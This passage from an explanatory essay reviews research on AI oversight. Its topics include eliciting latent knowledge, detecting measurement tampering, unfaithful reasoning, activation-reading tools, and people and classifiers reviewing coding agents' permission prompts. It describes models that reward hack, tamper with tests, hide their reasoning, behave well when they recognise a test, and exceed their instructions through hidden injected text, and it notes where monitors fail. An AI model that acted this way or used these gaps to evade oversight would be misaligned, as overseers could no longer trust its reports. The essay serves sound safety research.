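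Limited communication can have the same effect. Suppose an assistant might face one common situation or either of two rare ones. If it can't send messages, it does best by always waiting. If it can send two different messages, it can use them for the two rare situations, where the person's decision matters most, and act alone in the common one. With three messages, it can identify every situation and always wait again. Because the rare situations can be as rare as we like, one extra message can move the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting. With the paper's payoffs, another two-message strategy that always waits does equally well, but raising one payoff slightly breaks the tie.

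When both sides play as well as they can, extra information or extra messages never lower the average payoff, even if the assistant then waits less. One reason to want it to wait more anyway, according to Garber and colleagues, is that the payoffs may leave out something people care about. The payoffs in the file-deletion table, for instance, don't include any value for being asked before a program deletes one's files.

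### Shared goals and rational people

In both live-approval models, the AI's goals are exactly the same as the human's. This is the hardest assumption to accept, since people oversee AI systems partly because they are not sure it holds. If Tong's robot earned credit for speed and lost nothing when a stack fell, it would never ask. An operator who had learned that the robot always reports hazards would take its silence to mean that the shelf was sound, although the chance of a broken bracket was still 30%. In a real warehouse with a stop button, she might then be less likely to press it than if the robot could not ask.

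Training on partial views could produce such a robot. If operators rate a smooth pick above an interrupted one, RLHF will discourage requests for review, except where operators also give low ratings for the accidents that happen when the robot doesn't ask. In Tong's example, operators would see most of those accidents. But in 10% of picks with a broken bracket, the grab looks normal and the shelf becomes unstable later, so the operator may never connect the damage with the grab. Where harm usually appears late or somewhere else, ratings would give the robot little reason to ask for review. Lang and colleagues also don't model an agent that tells the evaluator what happened, as an AI system managing someone's savings might. Such an agent would have another way to look better than it is.

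The models' assumptions about people are also unrealistic. Lang's evaluator weighs every possible explanation of a log, and Tong's operator knows her threshold is 34%. Real people may not notice that a system has changed, like most of the physicians who went on using the failing heart-sound classifier. Lang and colleagues expect practical problems to be at least as bad as the ones in their model. That seems right for the training result, because if a careful evaluator rewards hidden errors, a hurried one is unlikely to do better.

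The models are too optimistic about live approval because they assume a rational operator. A credible request works only if the operator knows under what conditions the AI asks and updates her estimate accordingly. Garber and colleagues also study a person who ignores what a request implies. In this version, the AI can still wait for approval less often when the person knows more, but, unlike in the rational version, giving the person more information can make the average result worse. An AI that shared the person's goals could therefore have a reason to show them less. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand thought only one or two steps ahead about what others would do, so this version may be closer to real oversight than the perfectly rational one.

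The operator can check the robot's requests. The shelf is still standing after she stops the grab, so someone can climb up and look at the bracket. If the warehouse did this for a sample of requests, and for a sample of grabs the robot had proposed without asking, the operator could estimate how often there was a real hazard in each case.

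## Asking a model what it knows when the sensors may mislead

If the warehouse operator could ask the robot what it had detected and trust the answer, she would not need to send anyone up to look at the bracket. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train an AI system to answer such questions honestly even when nobody can check the answers. Their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, uses a story about a diamond to explain the problem.

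### The diamond and the camera

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera's recent footage and a possible plan to predict what the camera will show next. People say which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out plans that lead to such videos.

Some of those plans stop the thief, while others let the thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. The owner sees a diamond on the screen either way. A predictor that correctly predicts this image after a theft must have taken the photograph into account. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. The predictor "knows" about the photograph in the limited sense that the information affects its predictions.

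More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on this approach, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every sensor. The owner would then have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

### Two reporters with the same marks

Developers could add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state. They would train it on simple cases, in which people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in cases people cannot follow.

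At least two very different reporters could pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

| What happened | Camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief failed | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
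| The thief took it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief took it and fooled the camera undetectably | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases resemble the first two rows, where both reporters give the same answers, so nothing in the training data favours the direct translator. Human mistakes favour the simulator. If people label 10,000 videos and get 50 wrong, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 9,950 because it answers the other 50 correctly. Training a reporter on labels from people with partial views can therefore undermine its purpose, which is to make up for those partial views.

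### Two fixes and their counterexamples

One proposed fix is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator exploits weakness 9. A watcher checks for weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this watcher gives the wrong answer, and training corrects the reporter.

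But training could instead produce a reporter that imitates a much more thorough watcher, who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would do as well as the direct translator on these cases, because the human operator can only use tricks that humans can think of. If the AI then exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, the reporter would answer that the diamond is still there.

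The other fix is to have AI assistants teach people about transistors and everything else the predictor has learned, so that the operator can use those tricks too. Debate is one possible way to train such assistants. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and the teaching works.

The predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, an automatic process that makes many small adjustments to a model to reduce its errors. Their counterexample is that explaining this knowledge may take far more computing power than acquiring it did. For example, a program that explains why a protein folds into a certain shape might take much more computing power to train than one that only predicts the shape. A developer with enough computing power for the predictor may not have enough for assistants that can explain all of its knowledge. The reporter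 could then imitate the best-informed human that the developer's computing power allows, and still miss the transistor trick.

Changing what training rewards has a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator answers "yes" whether the diamond is real or a convincing fake. But a reporter can vary its answers at random. If a watcher would put the chance of theft at 1%, the reporter could answer "no" in 1% of cases, regardless of whether the diamond was gone.

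ARC rejects a method as soon as anyone can describe a plausible case in which it fails, because a method that works on present systems could break down quickly once an AI can outsmart its overseers. These counterexamples don't show that failure is likely. The direct translator might be easier to learn, since the predictor has already inferred what happened, but finding out requires experiments.

### Four tests for tampering

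*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the diamond story into an experiment. Measurement tampering means making several measurements indicate success when the desired result has not happened. For example, a coding system might change the tests so that its program passes.

The researchers built four collections of text examples. In each, they knew the truth but hid it from the detector.

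| Collection | What should be true | Measurements | How they can all be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | A "diamond" is still in a list after a short program has run | Greatest shine, greatest hardness, printed description | The program removes the diamond, adds an equally hard rock and rewrites the other two readings |
| Stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | The AI in the story forges a website and records |
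| Rewritten texts | The original text meets a certain condition | The rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions lead to similar changes |
| Programs | A program is correct | 5 to 10 test cases | A wrong program passes every test |

A simple example of the last kind is a program that is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first one instead. It passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. This is tampering only in a loose sense, since nothing interferes with the tests.

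The detector receives a trusted set of easy examples, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted set, in which some measurements are wrong but no labels show which. It has to separate real successes from fake ones, even though all the measurements are positive in both cases.

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then fitted a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. Their best methods used these ideas:

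- If the measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with one of them. The researchers trained a probe to recognise such disagreements and hoped that it would also react to complete tampering, where every measurement is wrong in the same way.
- Fake successes may look stranger to the model than real ones. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones and hoped that it would be most confident about the fakes.

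Another method removed information about the combined measurements from the model's internal numbers before fitting the probe, so the probe would have to use something else. A fourth method left untrusted failures out of part of the training.

With a small model, the two probes in the list reached AUCs of 0.93 and 0.91 at scoring real diamonds above fake ones. The researchers could also set a threshold without knowing the true answers. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and the probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

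A threshold that catches nearly all fakes also rejects real diamonds. If the scores of real and fake diamonds form two bell curves of equal width, the first probe would reject about 38% of the real ones. Roger and colleagues are less worried about this mistake because in training it only gives some good work a low reward, but in live approval it would wrongly override the AI's decision.

Results on the other collections were worse. The disagreement probe did best on the stories but was far from perfect, and it beat the simplest methods on the rewritten texts. On the programs, no method beat the simplest ones. This is discouraging because checking programs is the closest of the four tasks to ordinary work. But the model was also poor at predicting which tests a program would pass, so it may have had little knowledge to extract.

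Roger and colleagues describe the diamond results inconsistently, saying in one place that the methods almost matched a probe trained on the true answers and in another that none came close. They state that no AI system was trying to avoid detection. A system rewarded for undetected tampering would learn to leave fewer disagreements, which would remove the clue the first probe relies on.

### Bob's wrong answers

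Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied models that give false answers although they have learned the true ones. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". When an addition problem includes Bob's name, for instance, the model accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

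The researchers fitted probes on Alice's questions and used them on Bob's. They measured success as the share of a gap that a probe recovered:

(AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUC of a probe that follows Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. In that test the average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling 0.87, so 75% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79. Recovery varied a good deal by subject and was only 40% on a set of science questions.

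An overseer may need only a warning rather than the true answer. The Alignment Research Center later took up this idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, seeking ways to tell whether a model predicts a diamond on camera for the usual reason or because someone will tamper with the camera. Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version by recording what the model's internal numbers normally looked like on Alice's easy questions and flagging anything unusual. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's easy ones with an AUC of 0.95, without any examples of Bob's behaviour.

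These results make the direct translator seem more attainable than ARC's counterexamples suggest. But the test was fairly easy. Each model still had to answer correctly for Alice, so training favored keeping the truth in a usable form. The researchers also knew all the answers, and no set of questions with known answers can include the transistor trick. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a probe for the truth from a probe for what a well-informed person would believe.

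More recent work studies behaviour that arises in ordinary training. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models reward hack, meaning they earn a reward without doing the task properly. The company built probes that can detect this signal while a model is working.

### Written reasoning as testimony

It would be simpler to ask the model in words. Roger and colleagues think this would work on some of their datasets, but that in harder cases a model would probably report what humans think, because it learned language from human writing.

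Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it. Researchers can test whether this reasoning is faithful by slipping a hint into a question. If the model gives a different answer without the hint, the hint probably decided the answer, and the written reasoning should mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

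A model's failure to mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that no hint decided its answer. Suppose a hint decided 100 of 200 answers, and the model mentions the hint in 25 of those 100 and in none of the others. If an overseer reads the reasoning behind one answer and finds no mention of a hint, the chance that a hint decided it falls only from 50% to 43% (75 out of 175).

Hints are a hard test because a model can follow one without working anything out. In a long calculation, though, it may need to write down the steps to get the right answer, which lets people monitor its reasoning. This protection seems to be weakening. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder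 to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models can also give a false account when they have no reason to deceive. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered the answers of 19 models while the models were still writing them. A measure of how unexpected each model found the text rose in all 19, so the change had registered internally, but almost none of them could say what had happened. Most lost track of what they were writing or repaired the answer without comment. When a model did mention something odd, it attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Larger models were not clearly better at noticing. An overseer who asked about the odd passage would have received a plausible explanation that didn't mention tampering.

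### Turning activations into sentences

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. People can use a probe to answer one question about them, such as whether a statement is true. Two newer tools instead produce sentences describing the activations.

The first is the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains how it works. Researchers save activations from the target, the model they want to inspect. They give the oracle a prompt that contains placeholder words and a question, and add the saved activations to the oracle's own at the placeholders. The oracle is usually a copy of the target with a small set of additional weights, which its developers train on about a million constructed examples with known answers, such as what instructions the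 target had received or which words came before and after the saved activations.

An overseer can then ask a question in ordinary English. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the question "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The oracle's answer may be biased towards whichever word comes last, so the researchers also ask the question with "evaluation" and "deployment" swapped and average the results.

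The second tool needs no questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the target together. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies more the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Similarly, if an artist who has never seen a face can draw it accurately from a witness's description, the description probably contained the right details.

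This is ingenious, because the reconstruction can be checked against the original activation. But a match only shows that the second copy understood the description. If the first copy wrote "harbour" whenever the activation contained information about a fooled camera, and the second copy learned this code, they could rebuild the numbers perfectly while a human reader wrongly concluded that the activation was about harbours. A description can therefore be plausible but wrong, as a saliency map can. Both copies start out as ordinary language models, which probably keeps most words close to their usual meaning, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being faithful, or even readable.

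### Testing a translation against a known fact

Researchers can test a translator by putting a fact into a model and checking whether the translator finds it. In the Taboo test, they train a model to give clues about a secret word without saying it. The word appears nowhere in the text, but the researchers know what it is, so they can mark the translator's answer right or wrong.

According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), earlier work found that oracles can recover information that a model learned in training, even if the text they are given does not contain it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested them on tasks very unlike their training, which matters because an overseer will mostly want to ask about things nobody thought to train them for.

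But extra training on activations from the Taboo models could give the oracle blind spots for particular concepts instead of making it better at interpreting those models. An auditor who used such an oracle to look for one of those concepts would find nothing, and might conclude that the concept was absent.

Another test is to ask a question with a known intermediate step. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands presumably has to represent "France" before answering, even if it writes only "Paris". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool for reading such concepts from a model's middle layers. In their preliminary tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than two earlier versions.

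Researchers have also tested natural language autoencoders in a full investigation. They deliberately misaligned a model and had AI agents find out what was wrong with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with the autoencoders did better than those with the alternatives, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

When Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, nobody knew the right answer. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers had no answer to compare these descriptions with, so they looked for support by other methods, such as changing the prompt and using different interpretability techniques. Agreement between methods is reassuring, but methods that read the same activations may share a mistake.

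### Whether a translation can replace the missing evidence

Anthropic has already found a practical use for access to a model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when the company ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. When researchers subtracted the pattern of activations associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. This corrected the problem only partly, according to the paper, so 8% may still be too low.

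A tool can be useful without being very accurate if it makes different mistakes from the people it helps. Suppose human reviewers miss 40% of tampering and a probe also misses 40%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% gets past both. If the probe is a human simulator, it misses the same cases as the reviewers, and 40% still gets through.

The need for ground truth is a serious objection here. To find out which kind of probe they have, developers need cases in which the reviewers are wrong and someone else knows the truth. They can construct such cases with secret words or Bob's arithmetic, but not for facts that no human knows, so they have to assume that a translator that works on the constructed cases also works on those facts. An autoencoder can rebuild activations without human labels, but developers still need this assumption because someone has to decide whether the English is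 right.

I think a translation can still be used as a lead, though the objection rules out treating it as proof. If a translation mentions a photograph in front of the camera, someone can open the vault and look, and it no longer matters much how the tool arrived at the sentence. A translation that mentions nothing unusual gives nobody a reason to look. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using such methods to demonstrate misalignment but warns that "failure to do so tells us little".

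Anthropic uses the tools in much this way. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that its interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.

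Even a perfect translator could report only what the system had received or worked out. If an old satellite image led to the strike in Minab, a translator might have revealed the image's age, but not what was missing from it.

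## Coding agents and the approval button

Nearly everything a coding agent receives and does is ordinary text, so overseeing it should be easier than interpreting activations. But there is a lot of text, and the developer often has to decide whether to approve an action based on one line.

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that can act on a computer. The model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as open a file or run a command. The program carries out the request and adds the result, called the tool output, to the model's context window. The model uses this output to write its next request, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of steps, until the model reports that it has finished. Before some steps, the program pauses and shows the developer a permission prompt.

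Suppose a developer asks an agent to free up disk space. The agent lists the folders, finds a three-year-old note saying that the backup server has a copy of the folder "archive", and asks for approval to run a command that deletes "archive". The prompt shows the command but not the note or its age. The developer could scroll back and find the note, but nothing in the prompt suggests a reason to.

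*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user switched the prompts off or approved everything automatically.

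### A dangerous command in plain sight

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how closely people read permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

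Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The researchers gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier judges the agent's actions in place of the developer. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

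The testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and testers with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering prompt after prompt, is still the most natural explanation for the decline. But fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early.

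The testers did not know the project. They also worked in a disposable environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have cared less about a destructive command than someone whose company's customer records are at stake. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in the same announcement that made auto mode the default for many customers. It does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their specificity is unknown.

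Figures from real use support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which could be about right if nearly all the commands are safe. They reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they do not simply accept whatever they are shown. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But developers had chosen the mode themselves, perhaps based on how risky the work was, and an AI model graded the harm.

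Testers in the experiment could recognise the danger from the prompt alone, whereas the warehouse operator in Tong's model could not see the broken bracket however hard she looked. The 13.6% therefore measures a loss of attention rather than an inability to see the danger. Adding more evidence to the prompt would do little to help someone who has stopped reading it.

### When the command looks harmless

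An attentive reviewer can still approve a harmful action if the danger lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the approval prompt gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

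The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
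| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last version showed the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but left the reviewer to compare this with the instruction. Most of the improvement came from supplying the missing evidence. Arranging it may have helped further, but the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval that included no effect. When the violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the arranged version.

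Better evidence takes longer to read. At the median speeds in the table, 100 prompts would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the statement of consequences. Wrongly refusing safe requests also matters more in ordinary work, where few requests are unsafe. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would stop about 3 more unsafe requests with the fullest prompt than with the shortest, but would also wrongly refuse about 58 more safe ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a bank but not for a student's website.

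The statement of consequences also has to be correct. In a separate test, the software behind it caught 89.2% of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong statement could produce automation bias, and they have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice one.

### What developers say they do

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

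Developers who carefully review the code their agents write do not seem to review the agents' actions much more closely than other developers do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. This is a gap in oversight because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

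Warnings about risk may not help much either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Some developers may have learned of these problems through their own careless approvals, so the difference does not show that knowing about them makes people careless.

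Interviews reveal some of the reasoning behind these habits. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced developers, who set limits beforehand, worked out plans with the agent and reviewed the results. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. When reviewing, many used one or more of these shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
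- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They glanced over summaries and changes, expecting any problem to stand out.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know themselves.

One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Others insisted on understanding every line of an important system. The shortcuts make sense for small, reversible tasks, which made up most of what these developers delegated in the summer of 2025. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the habits may partly reflect one company's culture.

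### Looking for errors in finished work

When developers do check, they often check the wrong thing. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the silent defects, which passed the supplied checks. They went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those 65 they only did something general, such as rerunning the example they already had.

In one task, the agent's program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but a defect made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should then be zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in 5 of those they did not realise that the evidence showed a defect.

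In the first round, participants' confidence averaged 4.30 out of 5 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. Other tasks contained a visible defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem. Participants readily spotted these, and doing so seemed to make them briefly more attentive. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a visible defect and then a task with correct code. Only six people saw tasks in that second order, so the effect may not be real.

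A full record of the agent's actions does not easily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies, each with 12 people, on how users find errors in such records of a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the twelve attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three users noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

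The researchers then tried several ways of summarising the record. Users recognised only 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks were not equally difficult. Users who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

The final study compared the ordinary record with a new design built around that list.

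| | Ordinary record | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new design saved time but hardly improved accuracy, and it made people more confident in their mistakes. One likely reason is that the green ticks beside the requirements looked like an independent check. They were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick.

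### Fewer and larger decisions

People who cannot review hundreds of commands a day could instead set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this by having participants supervise a simulated day of agent actions. In an analysis of the first 94 people, written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the user wanted) than asking people to approve or reject each action. According to Salerno and colleagues, participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide on those actions when prompted. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were shown.

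Reviewing plans looks more promising, since plans are written for people to read and come before any damage is done. The 39% rejection rate shows that users engage with plans, though many may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous. A plan also omits any steps the agent adds later, and it may be vague. A user who approves "clean up the old files" doesn't know which files the agent will treat as old.

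Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. A developer can judge five related edits more easily as a group than one at a time. This works for edits to a copy of the code, which the developer can discard, but it comes too late for a deleted database or a sent email. Someone still needs to decide on those actions beforehand, and there should be few enough of them for that person to read each one.

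For these decisions, Mitchell and colleagues want developers of agents to build in cognitive forcing, for example by making the overseer judge first or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They ask employers to schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and bar anyone who benefits from an action's approval from approving it. They concede that users may dislike systems that make them work harder. If Anthropic's testers are typical, breaks alone would achieve little, because even fresh testers refused only one in six dangerous commands.

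Mitchell and colleagues' most useful proposal may be to plant known errors and see whether the overseer catches them, as Anthropic's experiment in effect did. With 20 planted commands, an overseer who catches 14% would find about 3 and one who catches 80% would find about 16, so an employer could tell them apart fairly quickly. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge staff for other purposes. They add that training an agent on a tired overseer's approvals could teach it to appear better without improving, as in Lang's installation example.

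### Handing the button to a classifier

The other response is to take most of the decisions away from people. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the classifier, itself a Claude model. A quick filter checks each potentially risky action, and a slower step uses reasoning to recheck any that the filter flags. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action it should block, or the tool outputs, which may contain hostile instructions.

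The classifier therefore also cannot see some of the agent's evidence. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding the evidence protects the classifier from manipulation.

In tests of that version, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The user who typed the request would usually know whether they had agreed, so an attentive person has an advantage over the classifier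 on this question.

If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, a classifier that caught 89% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of the rest would stop about 9 dangerous actions and 40 safe ones. The wrong blocks do little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. A person who rejected four safe actions for every dangerous one would probably turn the approval prompts off.

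One objection is that the classifier only moves the problem to whoever oversees the classifier. The developer now hears about an action mainly when the agent asks for help, or after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. An action that the classifier wrongly allows looks to the developer like any other step. A blind spot in the classifier also affects everyone who uses it, while a human reviewer's lapse affects only one project. And since the agent and the classifier are both Claude models, they may share some misunderstandings, so the classifier is not a fully independent check.

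The objection is right that somebody must still oversee the classifier, but that person is much better placed to do so than the developer at the prompt. They can give the classifier thousands of commands whose correct answers they know, count both kinds of error, and repeat the test after every change. The classifier's block rate also stayed flat however long the session lasted. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. Anthropic used the results to improve it, and its miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, auto mode now caught about half of those it had previously missed.

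Such tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and they can make the classifier look more effective than it is. The firm Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack each of three Claude models in auto mode through instructions hidden in web pages and other content, and never succeeded. But even without auto mode, only about 0.09% of the attempts on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves.

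Hossain and colleagues suggest a sensible way to divide the work between software and people. Their monitor returns "unknown" when the record is incomplete. Software could block clear violations, and people could decide the unknown cases after being told what information is missing. Reviewers would then get fewer prompts and have a reason to read each one.

Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. To do that well, they need to see what led to each action, and afterwards someone needs a record of what the agent did. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and only 41 said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

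## Recording and replaying what an agent saw

Financial auditors routinely judge work they did not witness. An auditor checking last year's accounts did not see the goods leave the warehouse or the customers pay, and must decide from invoices, bank statements and the company's own books whether the accounts are right. Someone reviewing what a coding agent did overnight is in much the same position, if somebody kept a record.

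### What auditors do with records

In the United States, the standard on audit evidence is AS 1105, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Several of the standard's procedures carry over to AI agents.

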